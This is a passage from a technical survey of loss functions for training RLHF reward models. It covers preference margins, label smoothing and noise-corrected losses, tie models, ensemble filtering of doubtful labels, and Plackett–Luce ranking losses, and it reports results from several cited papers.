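This is a bigger problem for a margin, which expresses the category in the units of the score. In the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 1 means that people would choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. The difference therefore measures agreement, which can be high even when the preference is slight. For example, Wang and colleagues told annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses and to call it slightly better. If everyone followed that rule, agreement would be near 100%.

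The labels contain useful information. Trained without a margin, the reward model in *Llama 2* was right on 54.5% of the weakest preferences and 79.1% of the strongest, and the other two categories fell in order between them. In log-odds, the four accuracies are 0.18, 0.40, 0.70 and 1.33. The last step is about twice as large as the one before it, whereas Meta's margins rose in equal steps. This check is rough because accuracy also depends on how well the model judges each kind of pair.

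In the Nvidia data, the stated preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. That supports treating the categories as roughly numerical, but the same annotators gave the ratings just before they compared the responses, so the two measures are not independent.

The effect of even a well-chosen margin depends on the scale of the scores, which can grow during training. The final Nvidia reward model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A margin of 3 is small on that scale, but it would dominate the loss in a model whose typical Δ is below 1.

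The margin and weighted losses also both keep increasing Δ on a pair labelled "slightly better", even though that label is evidence that the gap is small. The margin loss in effect treats every label as "at least this much better". A standard statistical model for ordered categories would handle this by estimating cut-points between the categories. The probability of "much better" would be σ(Δ − c), where c is the highest cut-point, so the loss for that category is the margin loss with a learned margin. The probability of "slightly better" would be the chance that Δ plus noise falls between two cut-points, which is highest at a finite Δ.

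Using preference strength as a weight depends less on the exact numbers assigned to each strength. If "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better" when it should count twice as much, the "much better" pairs have too much influence on the model, but the best Δ for a pair whose votes all have the same strength doesn't change.

### Margins without graded labels

Some researchers avoid asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's confidence. An ensemble of reward models can also estimate preference strength. Later work has taken the margin from the model's text predictions or from a different kind of human judgment.

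Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use text predictions to train reward models for role-playing chatbots. Their reward model keeps its ability to predict the next token, and their "act-adaptive margin" is

M = (next-token loss on the rejected response) − (next-token loss on the chosen response)

M is large when the model assigns the chosen response a much higher likelihood as text. If the rejected response is more likely, M is negative and the loss requires a smaller reward gap, which may limit the damage from wrong labels but also weakens the signal from pairs the model has not yet learned. As printed, the formula sums the loss over all tokens, so a longer rejected response tends to get a larger margin whatever its quality. The full method also adds a small next-token loss to the training objective.

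Fang and colleagues tested the margin on 7-billion-parameter reward models. The table shows percent agreement with human labels, averaged over characters that did and did not appear in training.

| Training loss | Consistency with character | Attractiveness of character |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| Adaptive margin | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| Adaptive margin and next-token loss | 68.6 | 66.4 |

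The gains are large, but the plain models were weak, reaching only 50.8% and 52.0% agreement on unfamiliar characters. In a more general test on 80,000 preference pairs, the adaptive margin raised RewardBench accuracy from 87.4 to 90.5. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, it raised the average from 66.8 to 68.1, although mathematics fell from 85.7 to 75.0. Margins that GPT-4o assigned to each pair led to lower scores, 88.2 on RewardBench and 66.2 on JudgeBench.

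The researchers also used the role-playing reward models to train policies with DPO. On the CharacterEval benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 3.26 with the plain reward model and 3.58 with the one trained using the adaptive margin and next-token loss. For a 32-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 3.51 and 3.73. In this case, the reward model with higher held-out accuracy also produced better policies, though the accuracy gap was unusually wide.

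Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, respond more directly to the objection about ordered categories. They argue that people give poorly calibrated numerical strengths, and propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. The score difference of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

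The training code treats Δ_weak as a constant because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the order of the weaker pair. The margin is itself a score difference, so it scales with the model's scores, and nobody has to choose a fixed number of points for "much better".

The paper gives this loss for reward models, but its experiments all use DPO policies, where a response's score depends on how much more likely it has become since training began. The main experiments derived the strength judgments from language-model ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset, and no experiment used human judgments of strength. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rates are against plain DPO, based on scores from UltraRM, a larger reward model.

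| DPO loss | Held-out accuracy (%) | Win rate against plain DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.15 | (baseline) |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.18 | 54.9 |
| Margin from ratings | 71.85 | 61.3 |
| Weight from ratings | 72.05 | 53.7 |
| Compared preferences, equal sampling | 79.97 | 57.8 |
| Compared preferences, random sampling | 71.09 | 62.4 |

Equal sampling uses each pair as the stronger one equally often, while random sampling uses pairs with strong preferences in that role more often. Equal sampling gave by far the highest accuracy but only the third-best win rate. The policy with the highest win rate had the lowest accuracy in the table. Chittepu and colleagues think that equal sampling fits weak preferences at the expense of strong ones.

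Their noise test raises another doubt about the 80% accuracy. When they flipped strength labels at random, accuracy under equal sampling rose slightly, even when half the labels were flipped and so contained no information about strength. The accuracy gain must therefore come from something else. Win rates did fall as the noise increased, so the strength judgments may still have improved the responses.

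The weighted loss, which did best in the Nvidia reward-model comparison, had the lowest win rate here after one epoch, at 53.7%. After a second epoch its win rate rose to 59.5%, while that of the loss with a rating-based margin fell from 61.3% to 56.1%. So the ranking of the two losses depended on how long training lasted, even with the same model, data and judge.

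## How should the loss treat noisy, tied or disputed labels?

A preference label can mislead a reward model for several reasons. The annotator may have made a mistake, such as choosing a program that doesn't run. The two responses may be equally good, so the choice between them was nearly random. Or annotators may persistently disagree because some want a short answer and others a detailed one.

Noisy, tied and disputed labels each call for a different score difference Δ. If the label is a mistake, Δ should have the opposite sign to the one the label implies. If the responses are tied, Δ should be zero. If people persistently disagree, Δ should be the log-odds of the population's preference, although a single score can't represent two groups with opposite tastes. These three cases can't be distinguished when each pair has only one label.

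*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines why annotators disagree, starting from 100 random examples in each of two datasets. They differed over length, format and taste, and over whether and how a model should refuse a request. Adding annotators would give a more precise estimate of how opinions divide, but wouldn't remove the disagreement.

### How often annotators disagree

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, lower than the 72.6% among InstructGPT's labelers.

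An agreement rate doesn't reveal its cause, since mistakes on clear pairs and random choices on ties can produce the same figure.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
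| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

If 48% of SHP's labels were random errors, the dataset would contain almost no usable signal. The program probably also flags pairs that are merely hard to predict, so these figures are poor estimates of how often annotators make mistakes.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the hard label with a target probability of 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.1:

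loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

The first term is the plain loss for the recorded choice, and the second is the plain loss for the opposite choice. The slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε), which is zero when σ(Δ) = 1 − ε. Solving for Δ gives

Δ = log((1 − ε) / ε)

The smoothed loss is lowest at Δ = 2.94 for ε = 0.05, log 9 (2.20) for ε = 0.1, and 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Unlike the plain loss, it has a finite optimum even for a pair with only one label.

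Because log σ(−Δ) = log σ(Δ) − Δ, the smoothed loss simplifies to −log σ(Δ) + εΔ. The added term εΔ penalizes the score difference and reduces the upward push on Δ by ε everywhere. With ε = 0.1, if the model scores the rejected response 3 points above the preferred one, the push falls only from 0.95 to 0.85, so a mistaken label that the model confidently contradicts still has most of its effect on the gradient. Smoothing matters more late in training. Once Δ passes 2.20, the smoothed loss pushes the two scores closer together, whereas the plain loss would keep pushing them apart.

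### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose random slips reverse each label with a known probability ε, below one half. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that cancels their effect on average:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

Apart from the constant, this loss differs from smoothing only in the sign of the second term. Its average over the label noise equals the loss on clean labels. Suppose L is the plain loss on the true label and L′ is the plain loss on the reversed one. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is right, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L − εL′. With probability ε it is wrong, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L′ − εL. In the average, the L′ terms cancel and leave ((1 − ε)² − ε²)L, which equals (1 − 2ε)L. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L.

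The corrected loss simplifies to −log σ(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε), so it adds a reward for a larger score difference Δ, whereas smoothing adds a penalty. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes Δ upward at ε = 0.1.

| Score difference Δ | Plain | Smoothed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.853 | 1.078 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2.20 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 |

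The corrected loss pushes harder in the wrong direction when the label is wrong, but right labels outnumber wrong ones.

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses. If 90% of careful annotators would prefer response A, and mistakes reverse 10% of all labels, A wins 82% of the recorded comparisons.

| Loss | Best Δ | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.52 | 82% |
| Smoothed | 1.13 | 76% |
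| Corrected | 2.20 | 90% |

Noise shrinks the score difference, and smoothing shrinks it further, while the corrected loss restores the original difference. With enough votes, all three losses still rank A first, so the choice of loss affects only the size of the scores.

In a theoretical analysis of DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues find that training with the correction needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as training on clean labels, which is 1.6 times as much when 10% of labels are flipped and 25 times at 40%. The corrected loss also has no minimum on a pair with one label, because the size of its gradient with respect to Δ never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε). A network large enough to fit each pair separately would therefore inflate its scores even faster than under the plain loss.

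An older approach includes label flips in the probability model, with the loss −log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)]. Chowdhury and colleagues, who didn't include it in their experiments, call it biased because its average differs from the clean loss. With repeated votes, however, its minimum is at the same Δ as the corrected loss. Its gradient also fades on labels that the model confidently contradicts.

### Random-flip experiments

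Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss on movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and reversed each label with probability 0.4. The table shows the average true reward of the resulting policies.

| Training method | Clean labels, plain loss | Noisy labels, plain | Noisy, smoothed | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
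| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The corrected loss performed best for both the reward model and DPO. Smoothing helped the reward model but hurt DPO, so results from DPO don't necessarily carry over to reward models. On Anthropic's dialogue data, whose true noise rate is unknown, 0.1 worked best of the four values of ε tested. A 7-billion-parameter DPO policy then improved its win rate over the starting model by 51% with the corrected loss, 46% with the plain loss and 39% with smoothing.

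Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, found no such advantage for the correction. They reversed up to 40% of the labels at random in a set of 20,000 pairs, trained 3-billion-parameter Llama policies on it, and gave the corrected loss the exact flip rate. The table shows win rates (%) against reference responses on UltraFeedback, judged by GPT-4o-mini.

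| DPO loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Smoothed | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Corrected | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The last row uses their own proposal, the sigmoid loss 1 − σ(Δ). It is symmetric, meaning that its values at Δ and −Δ always add up to a constant, here 1. If ℓ(Δ) is the loss on a correct label, flipping labels at rate ε changes the average loss to (1 − 2ε)ℓ(Δ) + ε. For ε below 0.5, the same model minimizes both losses, so the developer doesn't need to know ε. The gradient's magnitude is at most 0.25 and falls to 0.045 on a pair that the model gets wrong by 3 points, so labels that the model confidently contradicts have little influence on training.

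However, a hard but correctly labeled pair gets the same weak gradient as a mislabeled one. The minimum of the sigmoid loss also doesn't depend on the size of the majority. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the minimum is at an infinite Δ, whereas the plain loss has its minimum at Δ = 0.41. The sigmoid loss performed better even without added label flips, so either the original data was already noisy or some of the loss's advantage is unrelated to noise.

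Nishimori and colleagues directly tested reward accuracy only on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 73.9% with the Bradley–Terry loss and 85.6% with the sigmoid loss. With 40% flipped, it was 58.3% and 68.8%. Training lasted 100 epochs, which gave the model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss plenty of time to fit wrong labels, so the gap would probably be smaller for a language model trained for one epoch.

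### Targets from votes and graded labels

When several people have judged the same pair, a developer can use their vote share as the target. If two of three chose A, the loss is −⅔ log σ(Δ) − ⅓ log σ(−Δ), which is lowest at Δ = log 2, or about 0.69. Entering each vote as a separate pair with one-third of the weight gives the same loss.

A majority label treats a 2–1 split the same as a 3–0 split. If 75% of people prefer A, a majority of three random annotators chooses A 84% of the time. Training on majority labels would raise the best Δ from 1.10 to 1.69.

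Most datasets have too few votes for accurate shares, but graded labels can play a similar role. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, let the target Z take several values, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1:

loss = −Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ)

They assume that Z, averaged over annotators, equals the share of people who prefer the first response. To make this more plausible, they suggest defining "slightly better" in the annotation guidelines as "75% of the population would prefer this response". Annotators would then estimate how many people would prefer a response instead of how much better it is.

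Graded labels help because they are less random. If 80% of people prefer A, a hard label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.16. A label with three levels could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. Its average is still 0.8, but its variance is only 0.06. The gradient therefore has the same average but less noise.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 80,000 pairs. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" preference probabilities, from which they sampled labels at different levels of detail. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

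| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, even the exact probabilities added at most about half a point. The sampled labels satisfied the researchers' assumption by design, but labels from human annotators may not. The experiment also didn't test whether the better reward models led to better policies.

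Other developers assign the targets by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the example of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four strengths of preference, which correspond to a Δ of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The loss for a "slightly better" label is then lowest at a small, finite Δ, whereas with a margin or a weight it would keep falling as Δ grew. Afsharrad and colleagues object that nothing in the data justifies these numbers.

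### What to do with ties

The simplest soft label is the one for a tie. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answers questions using a web browser, gives ties a target of 50%. The slope of the loss is then σ(Δ) − 0.5, so training pulls the two scores together until they are equal.

Many developers discard close pairs. According to Liu and colleagues, Llama 3's developers merged the two strongest preference categories and dropped the rest. Liu and colleagues tested whether ties are worth keeping by training reward models on 32,768 pairs and varying the share of ties.

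| Share of ties | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 93.4 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
| 100% | 34.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

Replacing up to three-quarters of the decisive pairs with ties reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, and sometimes improved it. Training on ties alone failed because a model can minimize the loss on ties by giving every response the same score.

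By contrast, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that ambiguous or inconsistent labels made simulated reward models worse, and argues for filtering such pairs out. The two results are compatible because a close pair adds noise if the annotator has to pick a winner but is informative if the annotator can declare a tie.

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley–Terry model with a separate probability for ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, a parameter λ ≥ 1 controls how common they are:

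- P(A wins) = σ(Δ − log λ)
- P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − log λ)
- P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Δ is A's score minus B's. With λ = 2 and equal scores, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a probability of one-third. At Δ = 3, A wins 91% of the time and the chance of a tie falls to 7%. With λ = 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When the label isn't a tie, the Rao–Kupper loss equals the margin loss with a margin of log λ.

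The Davidson model (1970) makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares it with the Rao-Kupper model and finds that the two treat wins and ties similarly. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that ignoring ties biases the measured strength of preferences, and proposes a correction.

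Liu and colleagues consider tie models unnecessary because a reward model needs to score responses, not predict ties. They also object to tuning λ and to the extra parameters that five levels would require. In practice, a tie model differs little from a 50% label. Under Rao–Kupper, the slope of the loss on a tie is σ(Δ − log λ) + σ(Δ + log λ) − 1. For λ close to 1, this is almost exactly twice the slope for a 50% label, so the main effect is to give ties more weight.

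Afsharrad and colleagues avoid the tuning by learning the thresholds between preference levels along with the scores. The middle interval between thresholds represents "about equal". On held-out data, about 85% of the predicted levels were within one step of the annotator's. The thresholds need regularization, or they and the scores can grow together without limit.

### Finding doubtful labels with an ensemble

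In early 2024, Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried to separate good labels from bad ones in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and defined each pair's preference strength as the average of its ten values of Δ.

For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the models tended to score the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. In one such pair, with a strength of −5.86, the chosen response to a question about studying for a test was "That's a tough one", while the rejected response gave a paragraph of advice. A pair of nearly identical follow-up questions about a running routine had a strength of 0.003.

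As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 label a validation set. GPT-4's labels matched the originals in 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of pairs near zero strength and 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs. Ties would give agreement near 50%, so the lowest group can't consist mainly of ties.

The researchers also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the weakest 20% did worse than chance, and models trained on the next 20% scored about 50%. The strongest tenth didn't produce the best model. The training loss on that tenth quickly fell to zero, which the researchers attributed to the model learning superficial patterns.

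They tried several remedies:

- Reversing the labels of the weakest pairs turned harmful data into useful data.
- Soft labels also reduced the harm from those pairs and slowed overfitting on the strongest ones, but had almost no effect on ambiguous pairs.
- An adaptive margin, equal to the preference strength, improved accuracy on most of the data. (The printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on the gradient. It presumably belongs inside the logistic function.)

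The plain and margin-only models reached the highest accuracy on the original validation labels, then declined. The models trained with flipping or soft labels were more stable and did better overall on labels that GPT-4 had checked. If the held-out labels contain the same errors as the training labels, a model that reproduces those errors gets a higher held-out accuracy.

The benefits carried over to policies. In PPO runs without the usual KL penalty, the reward models trained with flipped or soft labels kept training stable, while the plain and margin-only models led to sudden jumps in divergence. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts, but the gains on ordinary requests were smaller. Each comparison used only about 100 prompts.

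The method is partly circular. The ensemble gives a pair low strength when its label conflicts with patterns in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on such pairs will do badly on a validation set that follows those patterns. The GPT-4 check is better evidence of real mistakes, although GPT-4 may share some of the ensemble's biases. Neither the ensemble nor GPT-4 can distinguish a mistake from a minority preference. If a third of annotators prefer brief answers, the ensemble could mark their labels as errors, and flipping those labels would remove the disagreement from the data.

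### When errors follow a pattern

Labeling errors are more common on some pairs than on others, but uniform smoothing assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. At ε = 0.1, it sets the same target reward margin of 2.20 whether the pair contrasts refusing to reveal a singer's home address with revealing it, or contains two similar follow-up questions.

Annotators make some errors because the responses are close in quality, and the plain loss already allows for these. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator picks the worse response 38% of the time when the true Δ is 0.5, but only 1.8% of the time when it is 4. When Aouad and colleagues trained on labels drawn from these probabilities, the trend they had found with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The remedy for this kind of noise is more data, and adding label smoothing shrinks the scores unnecessarily.

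Errors caused by misleading style are more damaging than random flips. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a longer response that contains a subtle mistake. The best Δ for the correct response is −0.41 under the plain loss and, at ε = 0.1, −0.32 with smoothing and −0.51 with the corrected loss. All three rank the wrong response first, and the correction makes the error larger. A shared bias can reverse the majority preference, which random flips at a rate below one half never do, and no uniform adjustment will restore the correct order.

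Such errors are also harder to find. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated annotators whose mistakes depend on what they are comparing. Algorithms built to filter out uniform noise had much more trouble detecting these mistakes. The annotators compared stretches of an agent's behavior, not text, but the same problem should arise whenever wrong labels form a pattern a model can learn.

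Pan and colleagues designed SelectiveRM to handle noise that varies between examples. It trains on scores for single responses instead of pairs. It matches each labeled response to predictions for responses with similar meaning, and leaves out a set fraction of the data where the match is worst. In a synthetic example, matching 60% of the data excluded every wrong label. They also report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. But if annotators make the same mistake on many similar responses, those labels will match one another well and stay in the training data. Fixing them requires new evidence, such as fact checks by experts or labels from annotators who don't share the bias.

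## How should rankings of more than two responses be used?

An annotator who ranks several responses to a prompt produces many comparisons but needs to read each response only once. InstructGPT used rankings to speed up data collection. Its labelers rated four to nine responses per prompt on a scale of 1 to 7, then ranked them, and the instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

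A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, usually written C(K,2). Four responses give 6 pairs, and nine give 36. With 33,000 training prompts, InstructGPT's rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the developers dropped the ties.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when the developers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. This happened because each response in a nine-way ranking belongs to eight pairs, so one pass trained the network on the same text in eight separate updates. The top response also wins all eight of its pairs, so a network that has memorized its text can get the later pairs right without learning why the response is good.

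The fix was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element:

loss for one prompt = −(1 / C(K,2)) × (sum of log σ(Δ) over all pairs in the ranking)

The network reads and scores each of the K responses once, and every Δ is the difference between two of these scores. The weights then change once for the whole ranking. Grouping also saves computation, because scoring nine responses takes nine passes through the network, whereas scoring their 36 pairs separately takes 72. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons. The developers report much better validation accuracy and loss after switching to grouping, but give no figures.

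The factor 1/C(K,2) keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the loss, as Lambert points out. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four. The factor alone would not have prevented the overfitting, because each of the nine responses would still have appeared in eight shuffled pairs. The same problem can arise in any dataset that pairs up several responses to one prompt.

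### The Plackett–Luce loss

Pairs from the same ranking remain dependent even when they are grouped. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, yet the pairwise loss treats that as a third independent comparison. If three responses had scores of 2, 1 and 0, independent Bradley–Terry comparisons would form a cycle 12.7% of the time, but a ranking can't contain a cycle.

The Plackett–Luce model assigns a probability to the ranking as a whole. It treats the annotator as picking the best response from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is its share of the remaining strength. If r₁ is the score of the response in first place, r₂ the score of the one in second place, and so on, then

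P(ranking) = product over k = 1, …, K of exp(rₖ) / (exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K))

and the loss is −log P(ranking). The last factor is always 1, because only one response remains. With K = 2, this leaves exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

The table works through the ranking A, B, C with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Step | Responses remaining | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
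|---|---|---|---|
| First place | A, B, C | 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.665 | 0.408 |
| Second place | B, C | 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Whole ranking | | 0.486 | 0.721 |

The three pairwise losses are 0.313 for A over B, 0.127 for A over C and 0.313 for B over C. They add up to 0.753, or 0.251 after dividing by the number of pairs.

The gradients are also close. The Plackett–Luce loss pushes A up by 0.335 and B up by 0.024, and pushes C down by 0.359. The summed pairwise loss pushes A up and C down by 0.388 each and leaves B unchanged. This similarity is expected because, under the Plackett–Luce model, the chance that A ranks anywhere above B is σ(r_A − r_B), whatever else is in the list, so with enough data both losses lead to the same scores.

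### How much a ranking is worth

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes how quickly the reward estimated with each loss converges to the true reward. It assumes that annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model, that each ranking contains few responses, and that the true reward is a linear function of fixed features. The last assumption amounts to training only the reward head on a frozen network, whereas developers usually train the whole network.

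Under these assumptions, both estimators converge on the true reward, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n rankings. The proven bound for the full-ranking estimator is worse by a factor of K², but Zhu and colleagues think this is because the proof is loose. As the number of rankings grows, the full-ranking estimator has the smaller variance, because maximum likelihood is the most efficient method for large samples when the assumed model is correct. In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, it had the smaller error for both four-way and nine-way rankings, and the gap was wider for nine-way rankings.

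A simple case shows the size of the advantage, which the theorem doesn't give in plain terms. Suppose all K responses are equally good. We can then express the information each loss gets from a ranking as an equivalent number of independent comparisons, each between two responses drawn at random from the list. The variance formulas give 2(K − H) comparisons for the Plackett–Luce loss, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and 3K(K − 1) / (2(K + 1)) for the split pairs.

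| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with Plackett–Luce | Worth with split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

A nine-way ranking contains 36 pairs but only about as much information as 12 independent pairs. Splitting it into pairs loses a further eighth of the information, so a developer who does this needs about 14% more nine-way rankings. For four-way rankings, the increase is 6%. These increases are modest, and they disappear if the Plackett–Luce model describes the annotators poorly.

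Longer rankings should therefore help under either loss, but early proofs did not show this. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that existing guarantees, including those of Zhu and colleagues, stayed the same or got worse as K grew. They proved a better guarantee for an algorithm that chooses which responses the annotator should rank, favoring those it is most uncertain about. After T rankings of K responses each, the learned policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(TK), so doubling the length of the rankings helps about as much as doubling their number. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) also found in experiments that learning took fewer rankings when each was longer.

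Lee and colleagues tried their algorithm with both losses. The split-pairs version ran faster. It also performed better, although large-sample theory predicts the opposite. Part of the speed advantage comes from the step that chooses which responses to show, and a developer with a fixed dataset doesn't need that step.

The best-known language reward model trained with the Plackett–Luce loss is the one Zhu, Frick and colleagues built in late 2023 for Starling-7B, an open chat model. According to the reward model's card, *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, they started from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. Using a language model as the annotator made long rankings cheap to collect, but any systematic bias in GPT-4's judgments affected all 21 pairs in a ranking. Starling showed that the loss was practical at this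 scale, but it did not show that the loss was better than splitting the same rankings into pairs.

### Partial rankings and the top of the list

Annotators don't always give a complete order. The simplest partial label names only the best of K responses. Its loss is the first term of the Plackett–Luce loss:

loss = log(exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)) − r_best

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives this version alongside the full ranking. This version is the ordinary classification loss, with the K responses as the classes. In the example above, the loss for naming A as the best of three is 0.408.

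A label that names only the best of K responses contains much less information than a full ranking. When the responses are equally good, it is worth 2(1 − 1/K) independent comparisons, which is always less than 2. Picking the best of five is worth 1.6, while fully ranking three is worth 2.3. This is consistent with *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), which found that rankings of three options worked as well as choosing the best of five in simulated driving and lunar-landing tasks.

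Between these two extremes, an annotator can rank the best few responses and leave the rest unordered. The loss then keeps only the first few Plackett–Luce terms. A developer might also truncate a full ranking this way, believing that annotators order seventh and eighth place less carefully than first and second. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports better alignment from best-of-several choices and partial rankings, but its method trains the policy directly, without a reward model.

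Other losses give the top of the list more weight. They come from research on search engines, where users mostly look at the first few results. LambdaRank multiplies each pair's loss by how much swapping the two items would change a ranking metric. The usual metric weights position k by 1/log₂(1 + k), so for equal differences in quality, a mistake between first and second place counts about 25 times as much as one between eighth and ninth. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes two methods that apply ranking losses to a policy's own probabilities instead of a reward model's scores. LiPO uses LambdaRank-style weights, and PRO contrasts the best remaining response with the others at each position.

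Top-heavy weights make the most sense for a reward model used mainly for best-of-n sampling, where only the top response matters. They also suit RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether the correct response scores highest. But in reinforcement learning, the policy also learns from the scores of mediocre and bad responses, so errors lower in the ranking still matter.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions two more options from the same field, RankNet and ListNet. RankNet uses the usual logistic loss on pairs. ListNet requires a rating for each response. It converts the ratings and the model's scores into two sets of probabilities that each response ranks first, then minimizes the cross-entropy between the two sets. This makes it a soft-label version of the best-of-K loss.

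*ResponseRank* (2025) ranks whole comparisons instead of responses. It orders them by strength of preference, treating faster annotator decisions as stronger preferences. Each comparison enters the Plackett–Luce formula with its score difference Δ as its score, and an extra item with a fixed score of 0 always comes last. If a group contains only one comparison, the probability is exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry model. With several comparisons, the loss also favors a larger Δ for quicker decisions, without anyone having to choose a margin in points.

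### Tests on the same data

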